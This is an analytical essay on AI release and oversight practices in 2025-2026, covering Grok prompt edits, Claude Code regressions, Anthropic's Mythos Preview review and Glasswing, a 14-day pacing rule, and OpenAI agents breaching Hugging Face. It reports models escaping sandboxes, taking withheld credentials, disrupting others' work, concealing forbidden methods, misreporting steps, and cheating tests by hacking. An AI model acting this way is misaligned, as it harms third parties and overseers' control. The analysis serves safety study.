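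A canary release would have been less useful than usual, because one public reply can reach millions of readers through screenshots. Shadow mode suits a bot like this better. xAI could have run the updated system on live threads for a few hours without posting its replies, and used a filter to check those replies for praise of Hitler. In its statement, xAI says it tests new models extensively before connecting them to the account, but it doesn't say whether the July update went through any of those tests.

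xAI went on using prompt edits for repairs. Willison (2025) records one from the following week, which told Grok 4, the company's newest model, not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences. The edit was meant to stop the model from giving its surname as Hitler after finding news of the scandal online. xAI also kept up its most visible promise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the company regularly published its prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

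It is less clear whether xAI now controls prompt changes. Its December 2025 safety framework lists the system prompt among its safeguards, since the prompt instructs the model to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users (xAI, 2025). Reviews before deployment cover benchmark scores and how well the safeguards work. One condition for release is a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. But if a model passes partly because of its prompt, editing the prompt can make the result out of date, and the framework doesn't require retesting after an edit. The framework deals mainly with catastrophic risks, so xAI may have rules for prompt edits elsewhere.

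Grok's offensive posts continued into 2026. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records another investigation that March but gives no cause for the posts.

### Claude Code's three changes

Programmers began complaining in March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic explained why in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had made three unrelated changes to the product, none of which altered a model's weights. Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which connects other companies' software directly to Claude, weren't affected.

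| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less capable answers |
| Past reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

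Anthropic made medium effort the default because Opus 4.6, at high effort, sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change to users in a message inside the program.

A slight average loss can hide a large loss on difficult work. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and medium effort handles them as well as high effort does, while success on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only 2 percentage points, but programmers will remember the hard tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made that option more obvious, yet most stayed on medium. The company restored the higher default after 34 days and called the original decision the wrong trade-off.

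The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Reprocessing a long conversation on every turn would take a lot of computation, so the servers keep a processed copy, called a cache. They delete the cache after a period of inactivity and must then reprocess the whole conversation when the user sends another message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team describing an extreme case, in which someone returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens, or word fragments, and their next message could use up a large part of their allowance.

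Anthropic meant to make that message cheaper by clearing old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. For example, a programmer might return from lunch and ask Claude to rename a database column. Claude works out that it must leave one file alone because another company's software still uses the old name. A few turns later, that reasoning is gone, and Claude changes the file to complete the rename.

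The bug also changed the conversation each time, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. The change was intended to save users' allowance, but Anthropic believes the extra processing is why some users ran through theirs unusually fast.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write at length. The third change was a prompt edit that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The limits also applied to the two older models, which didn't have the same tendency.

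### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Tests that start a new session and finish in ten minutes would never trigger it, however many the company ran.

Anthropic called this a corner case, but for some people it was normal use. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. One user's habits don't show how common this was, but Anthropic could have counted how many sessions its customers resumed after an hour and then tested the same pattern.

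Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause after it began looking.

Anthropic tested the word limits internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no decline. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits immediately.

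A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose Claude normally completes 70% of a set of coding tasks and the new prompt lowers this to 67%. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, because it removes some of the variation due to task difficulty.

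Broad testing also risks false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The 3% decline is more convincing than a single alarm because it appeared in two models. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or say which abilities the evaluation measured, so outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was.

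InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user had written a program to counteract instructions such as being "short and concise", and it improved the results. This is weak evidence, because those words aren't the limits Anthropic described, and other requests for brevity could have remained in the prompt without contradicting Anthropic's account.

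### How overlapping changes hid the causes

Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. From 26 March to 7 April, both the lower default and the caching bug were live. A programmer who had switched to high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed neither, while a colleague who used the default and resumed a session from the previous day could have had both problems. For six days after 10 April, none of the three changes was live, and then the word limits took effect.

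Together, these reports looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and no single cause would have explained them all. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, because training changes that looked good individually did harm when combined.

A customer could still measure the decline without knowing its causes. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted towards editing code before studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Some of this could reflect changes in the work people gave it, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim. But counting how often a model reads a file before changing it is useful, because that number can drop before many tasks fail outright.

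Such measures matter most when the system runs unattended. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a person at the keyboard sees a drop in quality and corrects it, while an automated process may carry the error through three more tasks before anyone notices.

### The routing error of 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier, with faults in the servers that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025. On 5 August, the company's systems began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but the share grew after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic between servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

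For more than three weeks, the error affected about as large a share of requests as a small canary release would, and nobody identified it. If the wrong servers gave bad answers 10 percentage points more often than the right ones, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate of bad answers by only 0.08 points. Engineers would have had to plot each group of servers separately to see it. An unrelated change then accidentally multiplied the share of affected requests by 20, to 16%.

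The share of requests also understates how many people the error reached. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If someone sends 100 independent requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, there is a 55% chance that at least one will be. In practice the requests weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. As a result, some people avoided the error entirely while others got a long run of bad answers.

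The second fault, a wrong server setting introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third fault appeared when engineers removed a workaround they had written in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug.

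Anthropic was already releasing such changes to small canary groups. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Its privacy rules, which restrict when engineers can read customers' conversations, also slowed the investigation. Those rules protect users, so Anthropic's decision to write more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live servers was better than loosening the rules.

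These repairs may have helped Anthropic confirm immediately in 2026 that its servers and API were working properly. But they covered the part of the system that had failed in 2025, and the new faults were in Claude Code. xAI had the same problem when it promised checks on prompt edits and then added the wrong instructions through code.

### Would Anthropic's new rules work?

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to keep measuring the effect of individual lines and to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model. These rules directly address the word limits, and would probably have stopped them if the evaluations included the one that later showed the drop.

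Testing lines one at a time, however, can miss harm that comes from a combination of lines. Anthropic said the word limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. A prompt with 20 instructions contains 190 pairs, far too many to test after every edit. It is more practical to test the whole new prompt against the whole old one first, and look at single lines only if the score falls.

The company also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the one with features still under test. That should reveal faults that internal experiments hide. It would have only partly protected against the caching bug, because the display change also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions of the public version. Staff would also need to work as customers do, with default settings and sessions left open overnight.

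Better code review might have caught that bug sooner. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving the reviewer access to more code. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty, and it did not publish how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

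Soak periods and gradual rollouts are the most promising remedies because they would give Anthropic a fair comparison. In March, its staff were trying to judge whether complaints were unusually high. If a random tenth of users had received the new default, staff could have compared them with everyone else on the same days. If Anthropic had also independently chosen a random tenth for the caching change, about 1% of users would have had both changes and 81% neither, so staff could have measured each effect even while the two overlapped.

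Anthropic would also need better measurements, since weeks of internal use had not exposed the problem with the word limits. In coding sessions, the company could track how often users undo Claude's edits, repeat a request or abandon the session, and report sessions that have been idle separately.

The weakest part of the promise is its scope. Anthropic will add soak periods and gradual rollouts for "any change that could trade off against intelligence", so these safeguards apply only if someone recognises the risk beforehand. The lower default would clearly qualify. The caching change might not have, because Anthropic saw it as an efficiency improvement that would clear some old text once. A safer rule would cover every change to the text or settings that reach the model, whatever its purpose.

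## Claude Mythos Preview: a check before internal use, then a limited release

In February 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, ready for its own staff. It was much more capable than anything the company had built before, and Anthropic handled it more cautiously than usual. The model had to pass a 24-hour review before staff could use it widely. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April, it gave access to only a small group of organisations, and only for cyber defence.

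### Why staff had to wait

A review just before a public launch comes too late to prevent harm inside the company that built the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use alone could pose unacceptable risks. Staff might misuse a model, or the model might pursue aims nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. METR wanted developers to publish their policies for handling these risks and to protect whistleblowers better.

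Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff could run these early versions as coding agents, with features such as "auto mode", which lets an agent take many actions without asking a person each time. Early results suggested that Mythos Preview would be an unusually large advance. If it were misaligned, it could damage Anthropic's systems from the inside, so the company required a review before internal use for the first time.

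For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model. Meanwhile, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They included the following:

| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Another model put Mythos Preview into invented situations | Deception, help with misuse and other bad behaviour |
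| Researchers altered its internal state to suppress evaluation awareness | Good behaviour that depended on recognising a test |
| Tests of its ability to get round safeguards | Whether existing monitoring would still work |
| Checks for sandbagging | Deliberately poor results on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Measurements of how well it reasoned without writing anything down | Room for plans that no monitor could read |
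| A replay of a week of real coding requests from staff | Bad behaviour in everyday work |
| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Cheating on tasks |
| Attacks by security specialists | Willingness to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys |

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which Anthropic's research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention any limits set beforehand, such as a number of deceptive replies that would have kept the block in place, so the leaders had to judge the evidence as a whole.

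The evidence was mostly reassuring. The testers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and when someone gave it a malicious system prompt, it told the user about the prompt instead of obeying. But the model was also better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't, and on difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

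### What appeared in internal use

Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, during a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out when it sent an unexpected email. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The secured computer was separate from the systems that held the model's weights, so the model had not escaped from Anthropic.

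Other incidents disrupted people's work or exposed information. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. It published internal technical material against the wishes of the person it was working for. In several cases it obtained login details that staff had deliberately kept from it, including some for messaging and code storage.

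The model occasionally tried to hide what it had done. Once, after getting an exact answer by a forbidden method, it reasoned that the answer it gave should not look too accurate. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment, even when its written reasoning was ambiguous.

All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Automated monitoring gave the following rates for internal use, where a completion is one response from the model:

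| Behaviour | Rate or count |
|---|---|
| Tried to get round a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Started another agent with more access than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Was clearly dishonest | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Tried to manipulate an AI judge that was marking its work | Fewer than 10 cases |

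These rates cover only the cases that the monitoring detected, and it is least likely to detect the most skilful concealment, so the true rates could be higher.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the tasks people had given it, by means they wouldn't have wanted, rather than pursuing a hidden goal. That makes a deliberate attack on the company less likely, but researchers still lost their evaluations.

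Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but could still be more dangerous. Anthropic compares this to mountaineering, where skilled guides may be more careful but also take their clients to more dangerous places. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow. People also trust it with more work and watch it less closely. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but staff give it twice as many tasks and each incident does four times as much damage. The total harm is then four times as great, even though a test would show that the model misbehaves less often.

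### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic acknowledged that the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviours. It gave three reasons:

- **The tests were too short and too few.** The model that ran the automated audit struggled to fake very long working sessions convincingly, and the worst behaviours were too rare to show up without a large number of them.
- **The testing group was small.** Restricting access kept the risk down, but it also meant that the model met far fewer kinds of work than it later would across the company.
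- **The deadline favoured obvious faults.** With 24 hours to work in, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Behaviour this rare was hard to find in testing. Testers need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 0.01% of them, and 1.5 million if it happens in 0.0002%. Anthropic's standard audit has 2,300 sessions. Those sessions are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they should reveal it faster than ordinary use does, but only if the audit can imitate the conditions in which it occurs.

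Replaying a week of staff requests was a sensible way to get more realistic material, but like shadow mode, it was probably a poor test of long sessions.

The size of the testing group may have mattered as much as the deadline. If 36 incidents were spread evenly over the six weeks between the start of internal use and the publication of the system card, the chance of an incident on any given day was only 58%, even with the whole company using the model. A testing group that used the model a hundredth as much would have had a daily chance of an incident below 1%.

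A staged internal rollout would have been a good compromise. After the 24-hour review, Anthropic could have given the model to a tenth of its staff for two weeks, with no access to shared servers. On the same assumptions, that group would have had a 70% chance of at least one incident, and the damage would probably have been smaller.

During training, the model had also tried to get past network restrictions to download data and take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic's staff knew of similar behaviour before internal use began, but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. Anthropic considered the resulting risk manageable, but wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

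Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use. This is reasonable, because a day of testing is a small burden and could stop a model that steals its own weights when asked. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass as evidence about rare behaviour in long sessions, because the review hardly tested for it.

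Internal use then served as a canary release. Monitoring found the faults, and Anthropic changed the model's training before the April release. A few outside pilot users had also received earlier versions but reported no serious incidents. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, though Anthropic saw no more of the severe misbehaviour.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the April release mainly because the model could help hackers. In tests, Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and had worked out how to exploit them without human help. Software companies can use that ability to repair their products, but a general release would have given it at the same time to criminals, who could use it to break into those products.

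Anthropic instead offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Under the terms, they could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic chose partners that could repair software before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, did not require it to withhold the model. In its summary of the model's risks under the policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low. The summary covered chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks, which were the main reason for the restriction.

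Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to release the model to everyone. Its leaders chose to limit the release, a better decision than the policy required. But outsiders can't count on a voluntary restriction, since a company under more commercial pressure could follow the same rules and release its model to everyone.

Limiting the number of users also does more to prevent misuse than to prevent accidents. If a partner maintains widely used software, a reckless action by the model in that partner's systems could affect many other people. Anthropic therefore urged its partners not to use the model where mistakes would be hard to reverse, and warned that auto mode would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

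The limit on who could use the model may have failed on the day the model was announced. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post sharply critical of Anthropic on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, says an unauthorised group gained access to it that day. The post mentions this only in passing, and it is weak evidence for how the group got in or what it did with the model.

Such a leak is plausible because outsiders could get in through any employee or contractor with a login. Anthropic could at least close a stolen account.

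### How access widened

Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described it as being in the same tier as Mythos, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called Fable 5 the smartest model available to the general public. Mythos itself remained restricted. In July, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* still cited it as an example of a model that Anthropic had chosen to keep from the public.

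Fable 5 came with limits on its use. In the view of Interconnects, the model's safety features were changing the kind of access people had to the most advanced AI. Goldman reports that Anthropic secretly made the model less useful for AI research as one of these limits, and dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

Restricting a dangerous task can be a good way to release a model widely, but Anthropic should have told its users about the restriction. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a secretly limited model can't tell a deliberate restriction from a bug, and may build on the bad result. Secret restrictions would also make complaints harder to investigate, and the people investigating complaints about Claude Code already had trouble separating three accidental causes.

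The delay's benefit to defenders is harder to judge. They had about two months between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, but finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it and customers install the repair in time. Suppose the partners found flaws at a steady rate for 60 days, and each flaw took 30 days to fix everywhere. Only the flaws found in the first 30 days, half of the total, would be fixed by the time the public got a similar model. If each repair took 45 days, the share would fall to a quarter. A head start therefore helps organisations much more if they can update their software quickly.

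*Proposal*, a post recommending a "Glasswing standard" for other releases, says the programme has already paid off because people learned in advance how sharply the model had raised cyber capabilities, which made the danger more widely understood. Publishing test results might have achieved much of this benefit. The case for giving partners access depends on how many serious flaws they fixed before attackers could use them.

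According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of the company's lead of several months. But he counts from the internal testing in February, and any careful launch would have required some of that time.

OpenAI tried a different kind of staged release in 2019 with a text generator called GPT-2. Fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, OpenAI published only a small version in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each step gave everyone a more powerful model, and OpenAI couldn't reverse any of them because it was publishing the weights. Anthropic gave its full model to a few organisations and could withdraw it at any time. It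 also had better evidence of danger, since Mythos Preview had already found and exploited real flaws, while OpenAI was mostly worried about what people might do with GPT-2. Tech Trenches, which notes that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, sees both cases as part of a long habit of frightening announcements, but that habit doesn't show that the later warning was wrong.

AI Futures Notes warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, its staff can spend the months of delay using the model to build a stronger one. The public then sees a cautious company while the most capable systems move further ahead out of public view, and Project Glasswing did nothing to prevent this.

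### A 14-day wait before building the next model

Anthropic addressed part of that problem on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined principles for AI laws and voluntary steps for Anthropic. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this period may grow.

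The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without people, but might be able to soon. There is some evidence that the process has begun. METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

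Amodei also proposed a legal version that would apply to every company at the frontier and last much longer.

| | 24-hour review | 14-day wait | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Wide use in agentic internal tools | Research to improve future models | Research to improve future models |
| What ends it | Approval by research leaders | Time | Time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
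| Who can extend it | Anthropic | Anthropic | A qualified agency |

The 24-hour review is a gate, while the 14-day wait is closer to a soak period with one kind of use switched off. Nobody has to approve anything on day 15. Staff can use the model for other work during the wait, so the rule would not have prevented most of the incidents with Mythos Preview. But it would allow two weeks of monitoring for such faults before the model begins influencing its successor.

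In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argued that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks advanced AI may well wipe out humanity, imagined six more generations of models before Anthropic could no longer stop them. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Even that is generous, as Häggström acknowledged, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers will go on using the previous model. If they work at speed a with the old model and would work at speed b with the new one, a wait of W days sets them back by only:

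W × (1 − a/b)

Suppose the old model lets them do two days' research in a day, and the new one would let them do two and a half. During a 14-day wait they finish 28 days' work instead of 35, and once they have the new model they make up the difference in 2.8 days. A 60-day wait would set them back 12 days, and a 90-day wait 18. If the new model were instead twice as fast as the old one, the 14-day wait would set them back a week and the 90-day wait 45 days. A waiting period therefore slows large jumps more than small ones, as its supporters should want, but it doesn't stop the process.

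Häggström also objected that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. If a company might destroy the world, he argued, it should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. WPXI reports that he considers even six weeks a substantial delay, since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

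That is a reason for a law that covers everyone. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing such a wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The same reason is a weaker defence of choosing 14 days. By the formula, Anthropic would have lost 6 days in the first example if it had voluntarily waited 30 days, and its monitors would have had twice as long.

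Anna Wang has instead proposed a minimum testing period, with an auditor checking that the developer keeps to it. Amodei's wait would stop a company from using a new model for one purpose, but wouldn't by itself give anyone more time to test it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. A minimum period would prevent a launch date from cutting testing short. It could still become a formality if testers spent the extra weeks repeating tests the model had already passed, so an auditor would need to check which tests were run as well as how long testing lasted.

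### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Anthropic also announced in the same essay that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

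Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company could confirm any of this. No outsider had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Tech Trenches does concede that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but the disclosure is much weaker evidence about whether it made the next model safer.

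The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and that work often improves a model in other ways. Suppose a researcher uses the new model to write a program that detects false statements in coding tasks. A safety team can use the program to catch dishonesty, but it can also be used in training to reward correct answers, which makes the next model a better programmer. Anthropic decides whether such a project is exempt.

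The exemption is still sensible, because safety researchers most need to study a new model in the days after training, and a complete ban would prevent that. But Anthropic could narrow the exemption by waiting until the 14 days are over before training future models on anything staff produce under it.

Amodei's essay partly answers this by suggesting that an independent evaluator inside the company could judge doubtful projects. METR already has staff at Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such evaluators get less access than the phrase implies, partly because AI companies want to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic removed from the published findings most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

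Tech Trenches also complains that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking that the 14-day rule is followed or recording which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily. Every request to the model passes through its servers, so it could use software to block requests from its capability research teams and log every exemption. It could tell METR the date training ended and let METR's staff read the log. On day 15, METR could publish one sentence saying whether Anthropic had kept to the rule, without disclosing trade secrets.

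## OpenAI in 2026: harm during testing and a model held back

Anthropic held its 24-hour review before wide use by staff. OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 came even earlier, during the tests reviewers use to learn what a model can do. In July, models taking one of those tests escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

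### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox without direct internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harmful activity came from agents running a research model called Internal Model 1 (IM1), and a smaller share came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

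According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. The agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

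Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) recounts. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began, when an alarm went off about its own systems. The next day, OpenAI connected that activity with the attack and told Hugging Face.

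The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and went to Hugging Face because they thought it might host the solutions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so the days of intrusion didn't raise their scores.

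Some agents refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical". Refusals by individual agents give little protection when many agents run at once and share what they find. If 50 agents each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 99.5%. In July, one agent found 14 exposed logins, which gave all the others a way in.

### Seven weeks of warnings

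OpenAI had several chances to stop this before anyone outside the company came to harm.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
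| 4 and 5 July | An internal service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | An alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test |

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that responders had traced the hacking alarm to a hacking test, so it could easily have seemed that the test was working as planned. They needed a rule, written before the test began, about which systems the agents could touch and what would end the run. Without one, someone on call had to decide whether an agent whose task was hacking had gone too far.

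The repair in early July was a more serious mistake. OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used but kept running similar agents on the same impossible tasks, and these agents found a new route within a day. Staff began shutting the test down permanently 22 days after the June alarm.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later ran them on the tests' records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

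Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a case in which one failed test contaminated another. In a separate run, a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. A reviewer who looked only at that run would have missed the earlier failure that contributed to it.

### Why a gate at launch comes too late

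OpenAI (2026) said that IM1 was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, so a review before public launch would never have examined it. METR had warned a year earlier that models could be dangerous before deployment. This case supports that warning more strongly than the Mythos Preview case did, because the victim was another company.

Requiring review before internal deployment wouldn't have been enough either, because IM1 was still being tested, and a review that relies on test results has to come after testing. Testing can also be the most dangerous time to run a model, because testers remove safeguards to measure its full ability. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

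OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said the company would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For models at the next level, "Critical", it also required safeguards during development. But a developer finds out which level a model has reached partly by running tests like ExploitGym, so safeguards that are added only after a model is found to be Critical won't be in place during the test that reveals it.

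So the first review has to cover the test itself. Before a run starts, someone should approve how it will be contained, how it will be monitored, and who can stop it. This is reasonable for a test in which a model tries to break into computers, though it would be tedious for a low-risk test such as spelling.

### Three stages, with a review between them

OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it divided a model's life into three stages and said a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

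| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, for training, tests and experiments | Sandboxes, virtual machines, no live internet for frontier training, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work | The model's own training to stay within limits, controls in the software around it, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | The same kinds of protection, plus filters and refusals against misuse |

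OpenAI relies more on containment during training because it can't yet trust the model to behave well. In the research stage, a virtual machine separates the model's sandbox from the underlying computer, and another barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. This is a better test than a checklist, since the July agents escaped through flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The isolation makes training somewhat less realistic, because a model that will browse the web for customers has to train without the live web.

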